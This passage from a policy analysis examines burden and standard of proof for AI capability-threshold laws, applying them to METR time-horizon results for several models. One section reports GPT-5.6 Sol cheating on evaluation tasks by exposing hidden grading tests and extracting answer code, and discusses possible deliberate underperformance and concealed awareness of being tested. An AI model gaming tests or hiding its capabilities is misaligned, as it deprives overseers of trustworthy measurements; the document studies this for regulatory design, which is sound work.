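| About 7.5 hours, to within a factor of 10 | 80% | 10% |
| About 7.5 hours, to within a factor of 3 | 73% | 1% |

With the most specific prior, the regulator narrowly fails a 75% standard at the 8-hour line, and the developer easily passes a 95% standard at the 24-hour line. The prior has this much influence, without any new testing, because the measurement is so imprecise, especially on the upper side. A narrower interval would leave much less room for disagreement.

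The agency should choose the prior and publish it with the rest of the test method, before it knows which systems the choice will affect. If the official deciding a case chose the prior after seeing the measurement, that choice could decide the outcome. If the parties chose it, a developer would base it on the slowest plausible trend and a regulator on the fastest.

Giving every system a 50% prior probability of being above the threshold is a poor default, though it may look neutral. It gives a small model the same starting point as a market leader, and a regulator could then meet a preponderance standard with almost any evidence in its favour. A trend-based prior uses more information, but it makes a system's classification depend partly on what other systems have done. It would also make a sudden jump in capability harder to recognise, which is when a wrong clearance would do the most damage.

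A flat prior on a logarithmic scale is the best default for a first version of the rules because it is easy to explain and lets the measurement determine the result. The agency can also calculate q with one or two other published priors. Kaye mentions this kind of sensitivity analysis as a promising way to express how firm a probability is. If the classification changes with the prior, the agency has a good reason to order more tests. Evidence about the particular system, such as the developer's internal results, should enter the calculation as evidence and not through the prior, to avoid counting it twice.

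As of March 2026, METR considered it reasonable to switch to a fully Bayesian model, which would produce probabilities directly, but had not yet done so. Until a laboratory publishes such a model, an agency has to convert the results to probabilities itself or write a confidence test into the law. A confidence test needs no prior and is easy to check, but a statute that uses one should call it a "95% confidence test", not "95% probability" or "95% certainty".

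### Showing that a capability is absent

Under a developer-burden rule, the developer must prove that a system cannot do something. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi write that evaluators readily show what a model can do but rarely provide rigorous evidence of what it cannot. They use a one-sided test for absence. The law or agency sets a success rate, p₀, that it considers too high. Evaluators then run independent trials and conclude that the true rate is below p₀ only if so few successes would be improbable if the true rate were p₀.

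If a system's true success rate were p₀, the chance of it failing all n attempts would be (1 − p₀)ⁿ. With p₀ at 5%, the chance of 59 straight failures is about 4.8%, so that result rules out a rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence. *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) gives the same result as an upper bound on the success rate, 1 − α^(1/n), where α is 0.05 for 95% confidence. Ten straight failures give a bound of 26%, so a developer who reports that a system failed all ten attempts at a dangerous task has not excluded a success rate of one in four.

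A small test is also unfair to good systems. Suppose a system's true success rate is 1%, well below the 5% limit. Each of these designs gives 95% confidence, but they differ greatly in how often the system passes:

| Trials | Successes allowed | Chance that a 1% system passes |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 55% |
| 93 | 1 | 76% |
| 181 | 4 | 96% |

The last column is the test's power, the probability that it recognises a system that meets the requirement. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations reporting that a capability was absent had too little power for the policy claims they accompanied. Under a developer-burden rule, low power mostly harms developers, who can respond by paying for more trials. Under a regulator-burden rule, which would use the equivalent test for "above", many systems would avoid being classified as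 above the threshold only because nobody ran enough trials.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also describe a sequential test, which can reduce the number of trials. Evaluators update the likelihood ratio after each trial and stop once it reaches a limit fixed in advance. To separate a 1% rate from a 5% rate with a 5% risk of each error, they could stop after 72 failures in a row, and each success would add about 40 trials. The paper found savings of up to 40% on average when the capability is absent. The stopping rule has to be part of the official method. Otherwise a developer could check an ordinary test after every trial and stop when the result was most favourable, which would make the stated confidence level wrong.

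Testing several capabilities at once may require an adjustment to the error rate. If a regulator may restrict a system that exceeds the limit on any one of ten capabilities, and each test has a 5% error rate, a system exactly at all ten limits could face a 40% chance of being wrongly restricted. The simplest adjustment, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by ten. A developer-burden rule that requires a system to pass all ten tests does not need this correction, because a system over the limit on any one capability has at most a 5% chance of passing that test.

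All these calculations assume that the trials are independent and that the system performs as well as it can. Repeated attempts at one task usually give the same result, so 59 attempts at a single task provide far less evidence than one attempt at each of 59 tasks. If a poor scaffold would make a capable system fail as often as an incapable one, the likelihood ratio is 1, and no number of failures is evidence that the system is incapable. In Kaur's illustration, if testers would succeed 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against a safe one, a single failed campaign multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine. If they would instead succeed 85% of the time against a safe model, one failure multiplies those odds by only 1.5.

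Test results support a regulator's finding that a system is above the threshold better than a developer's finding that it is below. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that a success proves that a system has a capability, which sets a lower bound, but that the system may perform much better in real use than in a controlled test. To establish an upper bound, a developer needs the same evidence of thorough testing that an inability safety case requires.

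### The nuclear "95/95" criterion

Nuclear regulation provides a precedent for putting a numerical test inside a verbal legal standard. A reactor needs an emergency system to cool its core if a pipe breaks. eCFR's *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors* sets several limits, including a maximum temperature of 2,200 °F (about 1,200 °C) for the metal tubes that hold the fuel. Operators who use realistic computer models must account for the models' uncertainty and show "a high level of probability" that the reactor would stay within the limits, but the rule does not specify a numerical probability.

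In a 1989 guide, the staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accept a 95% probability as "high", mainly because engineers already used that level for similar questions about heat and fluid flow. Engineers commonly add a requirement of 95% confidence, so the criterion is called "95/95". The first 95% is the share of possible accidents, given the uncertain inputs, in which the reactor stays within the limit. The second is the confidence that the simulations have not overstated that share.

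The usual method needs as few as 59 simulations. Each run uses a random combination of uncertain inputs, such as the initial power level and the rate of heat transfer. If at least 5% of combinations led to a temperature over the limit, the chance that 59 random runs would all stay under it is at most 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. When all 59 runs stay under, the operator can state with 95% confidence that more than 95% of combinations stay under the limit. The same arithmetic applies to an AI system that fails 59 times in a row. Raising the share of combinations to 99%, while keeping 95% confidence, increases the number of runs to 299, the number in Kaur's example.

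Using the minimum number of runs makes the test more likely to reject a safe design than using a larger number that also meets 95/95. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, checked the method on a bell curve with a known 95th percentile. With 59 runs, the estimate was 41% too high on average. With 153 runs, using the fourth-highest result instead of the highest, it was 21% too high. They recommended 153 runs for their own reactor code at Idaho National Laboratory.

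An AI statute could adopt the same division of labour. The legislature would write "highly probable", and the agency would publish a calculation that satisfies it, such as one showing a probability of at least 75% under the official test and prior. The agency could then update the calculation without amending the statute. The 59-run test itself would not work for a time-horizon threshold, because it tests whether a rate is below 5%, whereas a system with a horizon of exactly 8 hours succeeds on half of all 8-hour tasks. Engineers can also draw simulation inputs at random from distributions they have specified, but nobody has a complete list of 8-hour tasks to draw from. Two related tools are guard bands, which move the pass mark away from the legal limit to allow for measurement error, and equivalence tests, which require a whole interval to fall within set limits.

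Other parts of the nuclear rules are easier to transfer. The NRC guide distinguishes uncertainty in the computer code from overall uncertainty and applies the 95% level to the latter. Overall uncertainty also includes uncertainty from the experimental data, the inputs and any simplifying assumptions. An AI agency that used only METR's published interval would omit part of the equivalent total. The reactor rule also lets operators skip the uncertainty analysis if they use an older, deliberately conservative type of model. Similarly, a developer whose system measures far below the threshold could be allowed to use a simple test with a large fixed margin.

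The eCFR text of the reactor rule also requires an operator that finds an error in its model to estimate the effect and report it at least once a year. If the error changes the calculated peak temperature by more than 50 °F, the operator must report it within 30 days and propose a schedule for a new analysis or other corrective action. A similar duty for AI laboratories would have covered METR's March 2026 correction, which lowered some horizons by up to 20%. The agency would have to define how large a change is significant, and it should require reclassification whenever a correction moves a system across the cutoff, however small the change.

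## Applying both rules to measured AI systems

Before putting a clause into law, a drafter can test it on systems that METR has already measured. Suppose the threshold is 8 hours. Either the developer must show that its system is below the threshold, or the regulator must show that it is above. The standard of proof can be a preponderance of the evidence, 75% or 95%, which gives six candidate rules. METR's results for four Anthropic models, from Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025 to Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, range from far below 8 hours to well above it. Newer systems have surpassed all four, but METR published a full interval for each of these four.

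### Four systems and six rules

The last column of this table uses the same conversion that gave 83% for Opus 4.6, which puts half a bell curve on each side of the estimate.

| System | METR's result added | Estimate | 95% interval | Probability above 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 1 h 54 min | 56 min to 3 h 35 min | Close to 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min | 24.6% |
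| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h | 83% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | At least 16 h | 8.5 to 55 h | 98% |

The calculation for Mythos Preview uses an estimate of 16 hours, which probably makes the probability slightly too low. The figures for Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 predate METR's March 2026 code correction, but reducing them by 20%, the largest cut the correction made, would not change any of the results below.

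| Rule | Restricts if the probability is | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer must show "below" at 95% | Over 5% | Cleared | Restricted | Restricted | Restricted |
| Developer must show "below" at 75% | Over 25% | Cleared | Cleared | Restricted | Restricted |
| Developer must show "below" by a preponderance | 50% or more | Cleared | Cleared | Restricted | Restricted |
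| Regulator must show "above" by a preponderance | Over 50% | Cleared | Cleared | Restricted | Restricted |
| Regulator must show "above" at 75% | Over 75% | Cleared | Cleared | Restricted | Restricted |
| Regulator must show "above" at 95% | Over 95% | Cleared | Cleared | Cleared | Restricted |

All six rules leave Opus 4.1 unrestricted and restrict Mythos Preview. Opus 4.1 would be above the 8-hour threshold only if METR had underestimated its time horizon by a factor of more than four, and even the lower end of Mythos Preview's interval is above 8 hours. Opus 4.5 is restricted only if Anthropic must prove "below" at 95%. Opus 4.6 is restricted unless the regulator must prove "above" at 95%.

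For these four systems, the burden of proof matters only at the 95% standard. At 75%, Opus 4.5 is cleared and Opus 4.6 is restricted regardless of who bears the burden. This is partly luck, because METR's estimate for each lies just outside the undecided zone implied by its own interval. With an interval as wide as Opus 4.6's, any system measured between about 4 hours 30 minutes and 10 hours 35 minutes would be undecided at 75%.

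Other methods would also change some results. Using private tasks alone, METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at 7 hours 11 minutes. With the same proportional uncertainty, the probability that it is above the line falls to 45%, and only two rules restrict it instead of five. METR's correction for noise in the human times cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%. A cut of that size would lower Mythos Preview's horizon to about 10 hours and its probability of being above the line to 78%, so a regulator held to a 95% standard would fail to prove that it is. Of the four classifications, only Opus 4.1's is not open to dispute over method.

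### A result that depends on the redraw

Opus 4.5 barely passes the 75% test. If METR had measured its time horizon as just over 3 minutes longer, with the same proportional uncertainty, Anthropic would have failed the test.

METR's January 2026 update shows how fragile such a pass is, because it contains several versions of the result. The original estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes appears twice with slightly different intervals, which is normal when tasks are randomly resampled. METR also ran the model on the same tasks with new testing software, and then on the larger suite of 228 tasks.

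| Version | Estimate | 95% interval | Probability above 8 hours | Developer's 75% test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 announcement | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min | 24.6% | Pass |
| January list of old and new estimates | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 50 min to 21 h 8 min | 25.1% | Fail |
| January software comparison, old software | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 44 min to 21 h 25 min | 25.3% | Fail |
| January software comparison, new software | 4 h 30 min | 1 h 46 min to 20 h 58 min | 23.2% | Pass |
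| Larger suite | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | 16.7% | Pass |

The model is the same in each of these rows. An agency that wrote a 75% test into its rules would therefore need to fix the number of redraws and the starting point of the random number generator, or a developer could repeat the calculation until it passed. The agency could also treat any result within a percentage point or two of the cutoff as a reason to order more testing.

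Like random redraws, uncertainty in human times has a small effect that can change a result. ErnestScribbler found that counting this uncertainty widens the intervals by 14%. Widening the December intervals by that much raises the probability for Opus 4.5 to 27%, so Anthropic fails. It would not change any result for the other three models.

The larger suite raised Opus 4.5's time-horizon estimate by 11%, closer to the threshold, but made the system easier to clear as below it. The upper end of its interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times, which more than offset the higher estimate.

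### Who should pay for a weak test

When METR published the December result, it said that it did not think the high upper end of the interval reflected Opus 4.5's actual capabilities. The suite had too few long tasks to set a confident upper limit. METR's staff had also used the model and seen its results on other benchmarks, and they would have been surprised by a horizon of 20 hours or more. In a January note, METR nevertheless stood by the published interval, writing "we mean those error bars". The two statements are compatible because the interval is based only on the task results, while the December comment also draws on what the staff knew from elsewhere.

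An official could count the comment as evidence, but Opus 4.5 would still fail the 95% standard. The converted interval puts less than 3% of the probability above 20 hours, so ruling out that range lowers the probability that the model is above 8 hours only from about 25% to 22%. A more generous official might make the upper side of the interval as narrow as the lower side, which would lower that probability to 15%. Anthropic needed 5% or less, so it would have had to produce evidence about the range from 8 to 20 hours, which METR's comment did not cover.

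A shortage of long tasks hurts developers more than regulators, because it mostly raises the upper end of the interval around a time-horizon estimate, and only a developer proving that a system is below the threshold has to rely on that end.

One view is that the developer should bear the burden of proof. It expects to profit from selling the system and can pay to test it on more tasks, whereas the people a dangerous system might harm cannot. If a regulator had instead needed to show a 95% probability that Opus 4.6 was above the threshold, it would have had to allow the system onto the market despite an 83% probability that it was, and the public would have borne that risk.

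The other answer is that the agency should bear the consequences of gaps in the official test, because it chooses the test. Anthropic did not decide how many long tasks METR's suite contained, and on the December figures Opus 4.5 was three times as likely to be below the line as above it. A ban would have punished the company for a gap in METR's suite. A developer can't always fill such a gap quickly, either. According to METR, testing a model on the existing suite usually takes at least one to two weeks, but new long tasks take much longer because people have to write, check and time them. The January update came only six weeks after the December result, but all 73 of its added tasks came from a collection that METR had already created.

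The second answer is stronger on who should build the test. A suite serves every developer, so each has a reason to wait for a competitor to pay for it, and a developer that commissions the tasks itself may learn what is in them. The agency should own the suite and charge all large developers for it. This leaves open what happens to Opus 4.5 while the new tasks are being written, when somebody has to bear the consequences of the old suite. The first answer is better for that period if a wrong clearance would do much more damage than a few months' delay.

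In the extreme case, a model has no test result. METR's results page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a published horizon. Without other evidence, a developer-burden rule would restrict all three at every standard of proof, including preponderance, and a regulator-burden rule would clear them.

### How much sooner a developer burden takes effect

Because leading systems improve quickly, the choice of who bears the burden affects when they are classified as above the threshold. Placing it on the regulator instead of the developer delays that classification by the time leading systems take to go from the highest estimate at which a developer can show "below" to the lowest at which a regulator can show "above".

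With an interval as wide as Opus 4.6's, the one-sided 95% upper bound is about 4.2 times the estimate, so a developer can show "below 8 hours" only for a system measured at less than 8 / 4.2, or about 1 hour 55 minutes. The lower bound is about half the estimate, so a regulator can show "above 8 hours" only for a system measured at about 15 hours 55 minutes or more. The two cutoffs differ by a factor of 8.3, or about three doublings.

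The doubling time has been getting shorter. In its January update, METR estimated it at 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 (95% interval 107 to 161) and 89 days since 2024. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports a figure of roughly 3.6 months, or about 110 days, for the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues. At that rate, a delay of three doublings would last about 11 months, compared with about 9 months at the 89-day rate and 13 at the 131-day rate.

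| Width of the interval | Developer-burden rule restricts from | Regulator-burden rule restricts from | Doublings | Delay at 3.6 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As for Opus 4.5, December 2025 | 2 h 23 min | 18 h 8 min | 2.9 | 10.5 months |
| As for Opus 4.6 | 1 h 55 min | 15 h 53 min | 3.1 | 11 months |
| As for Opus 4.5 on the larger suite | 4 h | 13 h 36 min | 1.8 | 6.3 months |
| Half as wide as for Opus 4.6 | 3 h 55 min | 11 h 16 min | 1.5 | 5.5 months |

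Eleven months is probably too long. That figure is based on equal uncertainty about 2-hour and 12-hour systems, but METR's suite has plenty of tasks around 2 hours long and few around 50 hours. On the larger suite, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 3 hours 34 minutes and an interval that ended at exactly 8 hours, so OpenAI could have proved "below" at 95%. The developer-burden rule would therefore have started to restrict systems at a horizon closer to 4 hours than 2. Going from 4 hours to 16 takes two doublings, or about 7 months.

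The publication dates give an even shorter gap. Among the four Anthropic models, Opus 4.5 is the earliest that a developer-burden rule at 95% restricts, and METR published its result on 19 December 2025. Mythos Preview is the earliest that a regulator-burden rule at 95% restricts, and its result was published on 8 May 2026, less than five months later. Measured horizons rose faster than the trend over that period, and the lower side of Mythos Preview's interval was narrower than Opus 4.6's. Two dates are weak evidence, however, and an agency planning ahead should expect a gap of five to eleven months.

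With an interval like Opus 4.6's, the developer-burden rule takes effect about 7 months before leading systems actually reach 8 hours, and the regulator-burden rule about 3.6 months after, assuming the estimates themselves are right. The developer-burden rule errs by about twice as much time because the interval extends further above the estimate than below it. Setting both rules at 95% therefore does not make their errors equal on this suite, which matters to a legislature that considers acting too early and acting too late equally bad.

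Lowering the standard of proof shortens the delay between the two rules more than most improvements to the test would. Again using Opus 4.6's interval, the rules take effect about 4.5 months apart under a 75% standard and at the same time under preponderance of the evidence.

### Intervals half as wide

A suite with roughly four times as many comparable tasks might halve the width of every interval on a logarithmic scale. An upper end of 5.5 times the estimate would then fall to about 2.3 times (the square root of 5.5), and the delay between the two burdens would halve from 11 months to 5.5 months.

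Suppose the estimates for the four models stay the same. The probability that Opus 4.6's time horizon is above 8 hours rises from 83% to 97%, so a regulator can prove its case at the 95% standard and all six rules restrict the model. For Opus 4.5, the probability falls from about 25% to 8%. Anthropic can easily prove at the 75% standard that Opus 4.5 is below the threshold, but still can't at 95%, because the model's one-sided upper bound is 8 hours 50 minutes.

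If the agency instead starts from the larger suite's result for Opus 4.5 and halves that interval, the probability is under 3% and every rule clears the model. All six rules would then give the same result for each of the four systems, so the burden of proof would not affect any of them. It would still matter for a system measured at 7 or 9 hours. Estimates also change when the tasks do, as Opus 4.5's did in January, so an agency cannot promise a developer that more testing will lead to clearance.

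### A 40-hour line

A legislature that considers 8 hours too strict might choose 40 hours, one working week. Applied mechanically, the same calculation puts the probability of exceeding that threshold at 0.2% for Opus 4.5, 8% for Opus 4.6 and 7% for Mythos Preview. Under five of the six rules, all four models are classified as below the threshold. Under the sixth, the developer must prove "below" at 95% and fails to do so for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

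An official should be suspicious of these numbers. Mythos Preview has a higher estimate than Opus 4.6 but a lower probability of exceeding 40 hours, only because its interval ends at 55 hours and Opus 4.6's ends at 66. The suite has almost no tasks near either upper end. METR notes that most of the tasks behind its original calculation took people 8 hours or less. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the 228 tasks, including most of the longest, have an expert's estimate of the human time instead of a measurement.

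If the interval were like Opus 4.6's, a regulator with the burden of proof would need an estimate of more than 40 hours under preponderance, about 53 hours at 75% and about 79 hours at 95%. METR warns that its suite's measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, so a regulator relying on the suite alone could never restrict a system, however capable. A developer with the burden could still use the suite to show that a system like Opus 4.1 or Opus 4.5 is below 40 hours.

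The evidence on Mythos Preview would not settle its classification even under the preponderance standard. "At least 16 hours" does not establish whether its horizon is 20 hours or 60, so neither party could show that its answer was more probable. If the threshold is higher than the test can measure, the burden of proof would decide the outcome for the most capable systems, which the law is mainly meant to cover.

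Either party could bring other evidence. Cotra mentions AI agents that built a web browser and ported a large game, projects that would take a person weeks or months. A regulator could cite these projects to help show that a system can sometimes do very long tasks. But their instructions were unusually precise, and a few published successes do not show that a system would succeed half the time on ordinary 40-hour work.

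METR's newer suite includes much longer tasks, and Faisal reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish work that takes a person about a week, which is close to a 40-hour threshold. A system measured at exactly 40 hours has a probability of about one half of being over that threshold. Either standard above preponderance would therefore restrict it if the developer had the burden of proof and clear it if the regulator did. Under preponderance, the result would depend on small choices of method, which for tasks this long include guesses about how much time people need to finish them.

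The higher threshold would also have delayed restrictions by less than legislators might have expected. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, and she gave only a 20% chance of more than 40. By March she expected over 100 hours. If horizons double every 3.6 months, leading systems go from 8 hours to 40 in a little over 8 months. At a 95% standard of proof, moving the burden from the developer to the regulator could delay restrictions by about as long as raising the threshold fivefold.

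## Handling spoiled evidence, undecided cases and expiry

Each of the four Anthropic models had a published estimate that an official could use. But when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, in June 2026, it got three estimates, ranging from 11 hours to more than 270 hours, and did not endorse any of them. Officials will need rules for results like these, for evidence that only the developer holds, for systems that stay undecided after testing, and for findings that go out of date.

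### A test spoiled by cheating

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tasks more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test or breaks the task's rules instead of solving the problem. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained code that revealed details of the hidden grading tests. In another, it extracted source code containing the expected answer.

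METR normally marks such attempts as failures. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which makes the interval extremely wide. Counting them as successes puts the estimate far beyond what the suite can measure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* compares this dependence on scoring to a scale that shows 130 pounds for someone barefoot and more than 3,000 for the same person in boots. The probabilities below use the same conversion as those for the Anthropic models.

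| Cheating attempts count as | Estimate | 95% interval | Probability above 8 hours | Probability above 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 11.3 h | 5 to 40 h | 80% | 2.5% |
| Nothing (left out) | 71 h | 13 to 11,400 h | 99% | 75% |
| Successes | Over 270 h | Not published | Not calculable | Not calculable |

With an 8-hour line, the treatment of cheating affects the result only under a 95% standard. OpenAI could not show "below" at any standard, and the regulator could show "above" by a preponderance or at 75% even if every cheating attempt counted as a failure. With a 40-hour line, the treatment of cheating matters more than the burden. OpenAI could prove "below" at 95% using METR's usual method, but if the official left out the cheating attempts, the model would be about three times as likely to be above the line as below it.

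An official who rejects all three estimates, as METR did, and has no other evidence must restrict the model if the developer bears the burden of proof, and clear it if the regulator does. Clearing it would give developers little reason to train models not to cheat, since a ruined test would keep the product on sale. Restricting it might punish a developer for a bug that the evaluators left in the test.

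One solution is to count cheating attempts against whichever party has the burden of proof. Marking an attempt as a failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, and marking it as a success assumes that it could. The regulator would therefore have to prove that the model is above the threshold with these attempts marked as failures, and the developer would have to prove that it is below the threshold with them marked as successes. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the regulator would still meet a 75% standard of proof at the 8-hour threshold. At 40 hours, neither party could prove its case.

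The agency should try to repair the test before using any such rule. METR believes that the wording of tasks and prompts affects how often a model cheats. A laboratory could fix the bugs, explicitly forbid the exploits and rerun the affected tasks, which would take much less work than building a new suite.

METR had no reliable time horizon for the model, so it used benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. That was enough to decide that the model could not fully automate AI research. It would also support a finding of "above 8 hours", because METR had already measured Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. It is much weaker evidence about a 40-hour line. The scores also came from OpenAI, and an official who relies on the trend may miss a sudden jump. Under a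 test-result rule, the official could not use this evidence unless the statute provided for cases where the designated test fails.

Deliberate failure would be harder to detect than cheating. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol often reasoned about the test environment. A model that recognised a test could fail long tasks on purpose, and the results would look like ordinary failures. Transformer reports that Apollo Research, another testing group, found that the model mentioned being tested far less often than its predecessor, which could mean that it noticed tests less often or hid its awareness of them more. Officials who rely on a developer's claim that a model is below the threshold therefore need access to the model's written reasoning as well as its scores. OpenAI gave METR access to this reasoning.

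### Evidence that only the developer holds

METR's November 2026 assessment of AI-driven research at Anthropic was weak in a different way, because outsiders could not see most of the evidence. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at the company for over eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

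The redactions matter because Anthropic was close to a threshold in its own safety policy. A developer reaches that threshold when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). METR's main estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The conversion used for time horizons gives a 40% probability that the true figure is above 2, so neither side could have met a 75% standard from that estimate alone. Other analyses of the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

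Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that data on Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, towards the threshold. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic described the acceleration as "not yet by a factor of 2" in the public version of its August risk report, but in the private version called it plausible that the company had exceeded that factor. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

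A committee of the UK House of Commons then asked Anthropic for the full assessment, and Anthropic refused on 4 December. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, wrote that the missing material could accelerate other developers, and accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied under the same title, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne argued that commercial secrecy is a reason not to publish evidence but does not prevent a company from showing it to a committee. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to subpoena the company, which would make the request legally binding.

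### Access and the duty to produce

Byrne's distinction is a good starting point for a statute. The agency should be able to see everything relevant to a classification, including secrets it may not publish. Voluntary access leaves the developer in control of the terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes METR's access as "employee-like", but Lorica notes that METR's use of the company's internal systems and unreleased models was still restricted. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), the product of an earlier and lighter exercise, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed publication altogether, although it removed nothing. OpenAI could have blocked any conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol that relied on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat that evaluation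 as formal oversight.

Even when the agency can see secret evidence, outsiders cannot tell whether the agency judged it well. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that scientists can judge it themselves and spot evaluators who are incompetent or too friendly to the company. She accepts that some redactions are necessary. A workable compromise would require the agency to publish its reasoning and a list of the evidence it withheld, much as METR did, and to let a second expert with access to the withheld evidence review contested findings.

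Access powers work better when the developer also has a burden of production, because officials may not know which records exist. The statute should name the records, because a developer asked only for "adequate evidence" can choose favourable material. In May, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. The report cited a survey of the model's users, but METR thought the answers showed little about overall risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions lacked detail. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the private material that Anthropic supplied for a closer look, including an internal review, monitoring results and the survey questions.

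For a time-horizon test, the list should include:

- every attempt at a long task, including failed and abandoned runs
- the logs that show why each attempt failed
- the developer's own time-horizon estimates, with the method for each
- the strongest scaffold the developer has used with the model.

This duty can apply under either burden rule.

### Adverse inference

If a developer withholds a record that it has a duty to produce, the official can draw an adverse inference, which means assuming that the record would have hurt the developer's case. When the regulator bears the burden of proof, this stops a developer from winning by withholding evidence. The inference is less necessary when the developer bears the burden, because missing evidence already counts against it, but it still helps when a developer submits only its favourable results.

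A developer's refusal to hand over its logs is evidence that its system is above the threshold only if developers of such systems refuse more often than other developers. Suppose the available tests give a 40% probability that a system is above the threshold. If developers of systems above the threshold refuse three times as often as others, a refusal triples the odds from 2 to 3 up to 2 to 1, and the probability rises to 67%. If all developers refuse equally often because the logs contain trade secrets, a refusal is no evidence about the system. A legislature may still want to penalise refusal in that case, but it should recognise that it is imposing a penalty and not drawing a conclusion about the system.

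US law has both a strict and a lenient test for inferring that missing evidence was unfavourable. When a party to a federal civil case loses electronic records that it should have kept, the court may presume the records were unfavourable only if the party meant to deprive the other side of them. In trade cases, officials may make adverse assumptions about a foreign exporter that fails to cooperate to the best of its ability. The trade rule suits AI classification better, because an agency facing a deadline would struggle to prove a company's intentions.

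The clause should require the agency to ask for a specific record, give the developer a chance to explain, and consider whether confidential inspection would solve the problem. It should also limit the effect of any adverse inference. For example, an official might count each missing attempt at an 8-hour task as a success, which would affect a system near the threshold but could not turn a 10-minute time horizon into an 8-hour one. Anthropic's redactions would not justify an adverse inference by METR, because METR had seen the evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating would not justify one against OpenAI either, because OpenAI did not withhold the results.

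### A staged procedure

A law can also shift the burden during a case, so that each party has to act only when there is some reason to. In US employment law, for example, a worker who claims discrimination first proves a few basic facts that make the claim plausible. The employer must then produce a legitimate reason for its decision, after which the worker has to prove that the reason was a pretext. Only the burden of production moves to the employer in the middle stage, while the burden of persuasion stays with the worker throughout.

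An AI procedure could start with a much cheaper trigger than a full test. The following version uses an 8-hour line and takes about 90 days:

1. **Screening, one week.** The system attempts 20 secret 8-hour tasks once each. The case continues if it passes at least six, or if the developer's previous model measured 4 hours or more.
2. **Production, two weeks.** The developer hands over the listed records and gives the agency access to the exact version it wants to release.
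3. **Official test, three weeks.** The agency runs the full suite and calculates the probability that the system is above the line. At 50% or less, the agency clears the system. Above 50%, the law presumes that the system is above the line.
4. **Rebuttal, four weeks.** The developer can show an error in the test, ask for fresh tasks or submit other evidence. It has to bring the probability down to 50% or less.
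5. **Decision, three weeks.** The agency classifies the system, gives reasons and sets an expiry date.

The screening test would catch 98% of systems with a horizon of exactly 8 hours. If systems have the same slope as Claude Opus 4.6, it would also flag about 60% of systems with a 2-hour horizon but only 9% of those with a half-hour horizon. These false alarms are acceptable because they lead only to more testing. The trigger based on the previous model catches some systems that fail the screening tasks deliberately or because of a poor scaffold.

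Opus 4.6 would enter the fourth stage with an 83% probability of being at or above the threshold. Anthropic could object that the published tasks had inflated the result and ask for a rerun on new, private ones. If the rerun lowered that probability to 45%, this procedure would clear the model. But if the statute required Anthropic to rebut the presumption by showing a 75% probability that the model was below the threshold, the model would stay restricted, because the original 83% would have to fall to 25%. The drafter should therefore check the standard for escaping a presumption as carefully as the standard for triggering it.

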